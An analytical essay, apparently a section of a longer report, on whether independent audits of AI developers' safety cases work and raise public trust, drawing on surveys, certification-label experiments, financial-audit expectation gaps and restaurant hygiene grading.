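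Auditors may also work harder when they suspect a test, as hospital staff seem to do when inspectors arrive. The best defence is to plant faults in ordinary audits at random, often enough that auditors always have to consider the possibility of a test and the extra care becomes part of the normal audit.

Past mistakes could provide some test cases that evaluators wouldn't think of. A developer could give auditors the records it had before it discovered a real problem and see whether they found it. This works only for problems the auditors haven't heard about, which rules out the attack on Hugging Face, but a large developer presumably has had many smaller problems that never reached the news.

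Evaluators could use the same doctored safety cases to test whether audits help people tell which cases to trust. They could give members of the public the auditor's reports on sound and faulty cases, without saying which was which, and ask how confident they were in each model's safety. If people were 80 per cent confident in both kinds of case, the audit would not have helped them, however many faults the auditor had found. If they were 85 per cent confident in the sound cases and 30 per cent in the faulty ones, it would have helped a great deal, even though their average confidence would be lower.

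## Does independent checking raise public confidence?

Most people say they want someone independent to check AI systems, and in experiments a certification label often makes people trust a system more. There is much less evidence that checking helps people judge which systems deserve trust, because researchers have mostly measured how much people trust a labelled product. Even a large rise in trust could therefore be misplaced.

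### What people say they want

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a survey led by researchers at the University of Melbourne. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The researchers asked whether people would be "more willing to trust an AI system" if each of eight safeguards were in place, and overall 83 per cent agreed. The most popular safeguard was a right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86 per cent. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74 per cent. (KPMG sells audits, so it presumably would have liked a different order.)

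People may care less about outside checks than about human control or clear accountability, or "an independent third party" may mean little to someone who doesn't know who it is or what it checks. Even 74 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because people in this survey agreed with most things. When asked who should regulate AI, 65 per cent agreed that the industry should and 64 per cent that a dedicated, independent regulator should, so at least 29 per cent agreed with both.

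Survey questions are more informative when they make people compare options or accept a trade-off. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 per cent of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48 per cent who said the government should and 37 per cent who said each company should. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

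The summer's incidents don't seem to have created this demand. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and 89 per cent already wanted compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 89 and 86 per cent does not show a change in support, but support had little room to grow. Other opinions moved only slightly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August.

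People can want audits without believing the results. Those who support audits because they distrust AI companies may distrust those companies just as much after an auditor has passed their models.

### What a label does to trust

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and gender. Each person rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would trust an AI in one high-stakes situation, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes situation, such as recommending music. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, an existing certificate with 35 criteria that outside auditors check, and rated the same AI as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones.

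Some of that rise may come from the study's design. The same people gave both ratings, with an explanation of the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No control group rated the AI twice without a label. The foundation behind the label also paid for part of the study's sample, though it had no role in designing or analysing it.

The label's criteria cover data security, data protection, the reliability of the service and fair treatment of users, but not the AI's accuracy. Yet people's trust in the medical AI rose too. In separate interviews that Scharowski et al. held with 12 people, some noticed the omission and worried about "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected.

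*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, although trust in the AI rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The rise looks like trust transfer from the issuer to the AI. If so, a seal from an unknown auditor may do very little to raise trust.

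*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple label raised both trust and people's intention to use an AI, and a label listing the principles behind it raised both further. The first experiment showed the label to only some participants, which avoids the main weakness of the Swiss survey. But it had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages.

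Seeing a labelled AI also lowered people's trust in unlabelled ones. That drop in trust is warranted if the unlabelled systems failed an audit, but not if they are equally good and their makers never applied for a label.

The disagreement over whether labels work may partly reflect how much people trust a system initially. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites research on a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing. That would fit the larger gains in the Swiss high-stakes situations, where trust started lower. The paper's subtitle also raises the possibility that verification might be "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". If people can act on a certificate without trusting the system more, surveys of trust will miss some of the certificate's effect.

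### Could people spot an empty certificate?

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label whose colour she had assigned at random. She told participants that green, yellow or red showed how far a product met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, but not where the thresholds lay or how the seven criteria were combined into one colour.

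The colours therefore contained no information about the products, but people's trust closely matched them. The match was closer among people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly.

The participants had some reason to respond as they did, because Pfeuffer had told them the label meant something and they had little else to go on. Most people who saw a real AI certificate would be in much the same position, so a certifier with a respectable name and very easy thresholds could probably get a similar response. To test this, researchers would have to show some people a strict certificate and others an easy one, explain the rules of each, and see whether trust differed. That comparison seems to be missing from the research on AI labels.

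Products with no label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow label. A company that expects a red label is therefore better off showing no label, as some New York employers did when they paid for bias audits and kept the results private. Voluntary labels give the public little protection against this, but requiring every company to display its result would protect them.

### What a clean audit doesn't promise

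Accountants call a similar problem the expectation gap. Many people think a clean audit opinion on a company's accounts means the auditor has looked everywhere for fraud and found none. The auditor promises only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts.

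Suppose a company makes a profit of £100 million and its auditor treats anything above £5 million as material. A manager who steals £1 million might go undetected even though the auditor did everything the standards require. The company could also go bankrupt the following year even if its accounts were accurate.

A 1993 study of New Zealand by the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what they deliver into three parts. Auditors sometimes do less than the standards require, the standards sometimes require less than auditors could reasonably do, and the public sometimes expects the impossible. All three could apply to AI. Someone who hears that a model has passed an audit may assume that the auditor read the test logs, that the developer's safety rules are strict enough, and that the model will never do serious harm. If the auditor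 skipped the logs, the auditor is at fault, but no auditor can promise that a model will never do harm.

The assumption about the rules is the most dangerous one for an audit limited to compliance, because it is reasonable but wrong. Take the earlier example of 1,000 safety cases, of which 800 are sound. Suppose that 50 of the other 200 are unsound because the developer broke its own rules, and 150 because the rules were too weak. A perfect compliance audit would catch the 50 and pass the other 950, of which 800 are sound. A reader's confidence in a case that passes should therefore rise from 80 to 84 per cent. Someone who reads "independent auditor clears new model" in a newspaper will probably become much more confident than that.

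An auditor could help by saying in the first line of its report that the developer followed its rules, but that nobody has assessed whether the rules are good enough. But financial auditors have explained the limits of an audit in their reports for decades without closing the expectation gap. It would be safer to also review whether the rules are good enough, since the public thinks the audit already does this.

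### Grades on restaurant doors

Restaurant inspections show how people respond when a real scheme publishes its results. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to post at the entrance. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that restaurants' hygiene scores rose and customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. They also reported a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness.

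The first two results are good evidence that customers used the grades and that restaurants cared. The third hasn't held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and that illness fell similarly in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. So the grades changed where people ate, but it isn't clear that they led people to safer food.

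A hygiene grade is only as informative as the inspector's standards. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. A visitor from Los Angeles would see the same letter in the window but couldn't tell from it that an A was much easier to get in San Diego.

There is little evidence on whether audits raise trust in other professions and industries. Evaluators of medical revalidation hardly asked whether it made patients trust their doctors more, but investors reacted more strongly to company earnings after a regulator began inspecting auditors.

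Comparing public trust in AI before and after audits began would be misleading, because trust changes for so many other reasons. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in May 2025, when hardly anyone outside the AI companies was auditing them. It also found that the share fell in 2026, after METR had begun publishing its reviews. That timing doesn't show that the reviews reduced trust, and a rise would have been equally weak evidence that they increased it.

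### Do published faults lower trust?

A developer might argue that publishing an auditor's criticisms will frighten people away from AI that is mostly safe. Pfeuffer's experiment partly supports this, since a red label lowered trust in the product below the level for an unlabelled one. But it didn't change what participants thought of the brand, which suggests that one bad result needn't ruin a company. (The brands were invented, so nobody had any loyalty to lose or grudge to confirm.)

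The opposing view is that an auditor who never finds anything wrong isn't worth believing. In the earlier example, the strong auditor refuses 20 per cent of all the cases it sees and the weak one refuses 8 per cent. Suppose people think an auditor is equally likely to be either, and then watch it judge ten cases.

If all ten pass, the chance that the auditor is the strong one falls from 50 to about 20 per cent, and the next pass justifies only 85 per cent confidence in a safety case. If the auditor refuses two of the ten, that chance rises to about 67 per cent, and the next pass justifies 91 per cent confidence. The two refusals therefore raise confidence in developers that pass later, although they rightly lower it in those that failed.

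This assumes people still believe that 80 per cent of all safety cases are sound. Two refusals might instead convince them that the whole industry is more dangerous than they thought, so they would trust every developer less. That would hurt developers, but if the industry really is more dangerous, the public would be better informed.

### Whom do people trust to check?

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that auditing can increase trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has real consequences. Surveys give some idea of whom people might trust, but the answers depend on the question. Fathom (2025), for example, asked Americans whom they trust to govern AI, a much broader job than testing it.

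| Survey | Question | Independent bodies | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests? | 72% (experts) | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | 56% (experts) | 35% | 50% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge whether a model is safe? | Not reported | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| Scharowski et al. | Who should award an AI label? | 37% (nonprofits) | 49% | 5% |

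Independent experts did best in both of the American surveys that reported a figure for them. Government did better than companies in three of the four surveys and worse in Fathom's. The Swiss preferred government to nonprofits, perhaps because they trust their government more than Americans do, so an arrangement that reassures the Swiss may not work in the United States. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either political party to manage AI. A government auditor there could lose the trust of half the public whenever the governing party changed.

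Audits that combine government and private bodies might earn more trust. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above", but among those who chose some arrangement, more than half picked either a public-private partnership or a multinational one. The question was about running AI systems, not auditing them, but the result is mildly encouraging for schemes in which government licenses and assigns private auditors.

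"Independent experts" may also be popular because the phrase doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Real evaluators have funders, former colleagues at the companies they examine, and access that a company can withdraw. Pollsters could test this by describing those ties and asking again. Many people might have no opinion. In Verasight's poll, 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to choose between the government and Anthropic, and METR and Apollo are probably much less well known than Anthropic.
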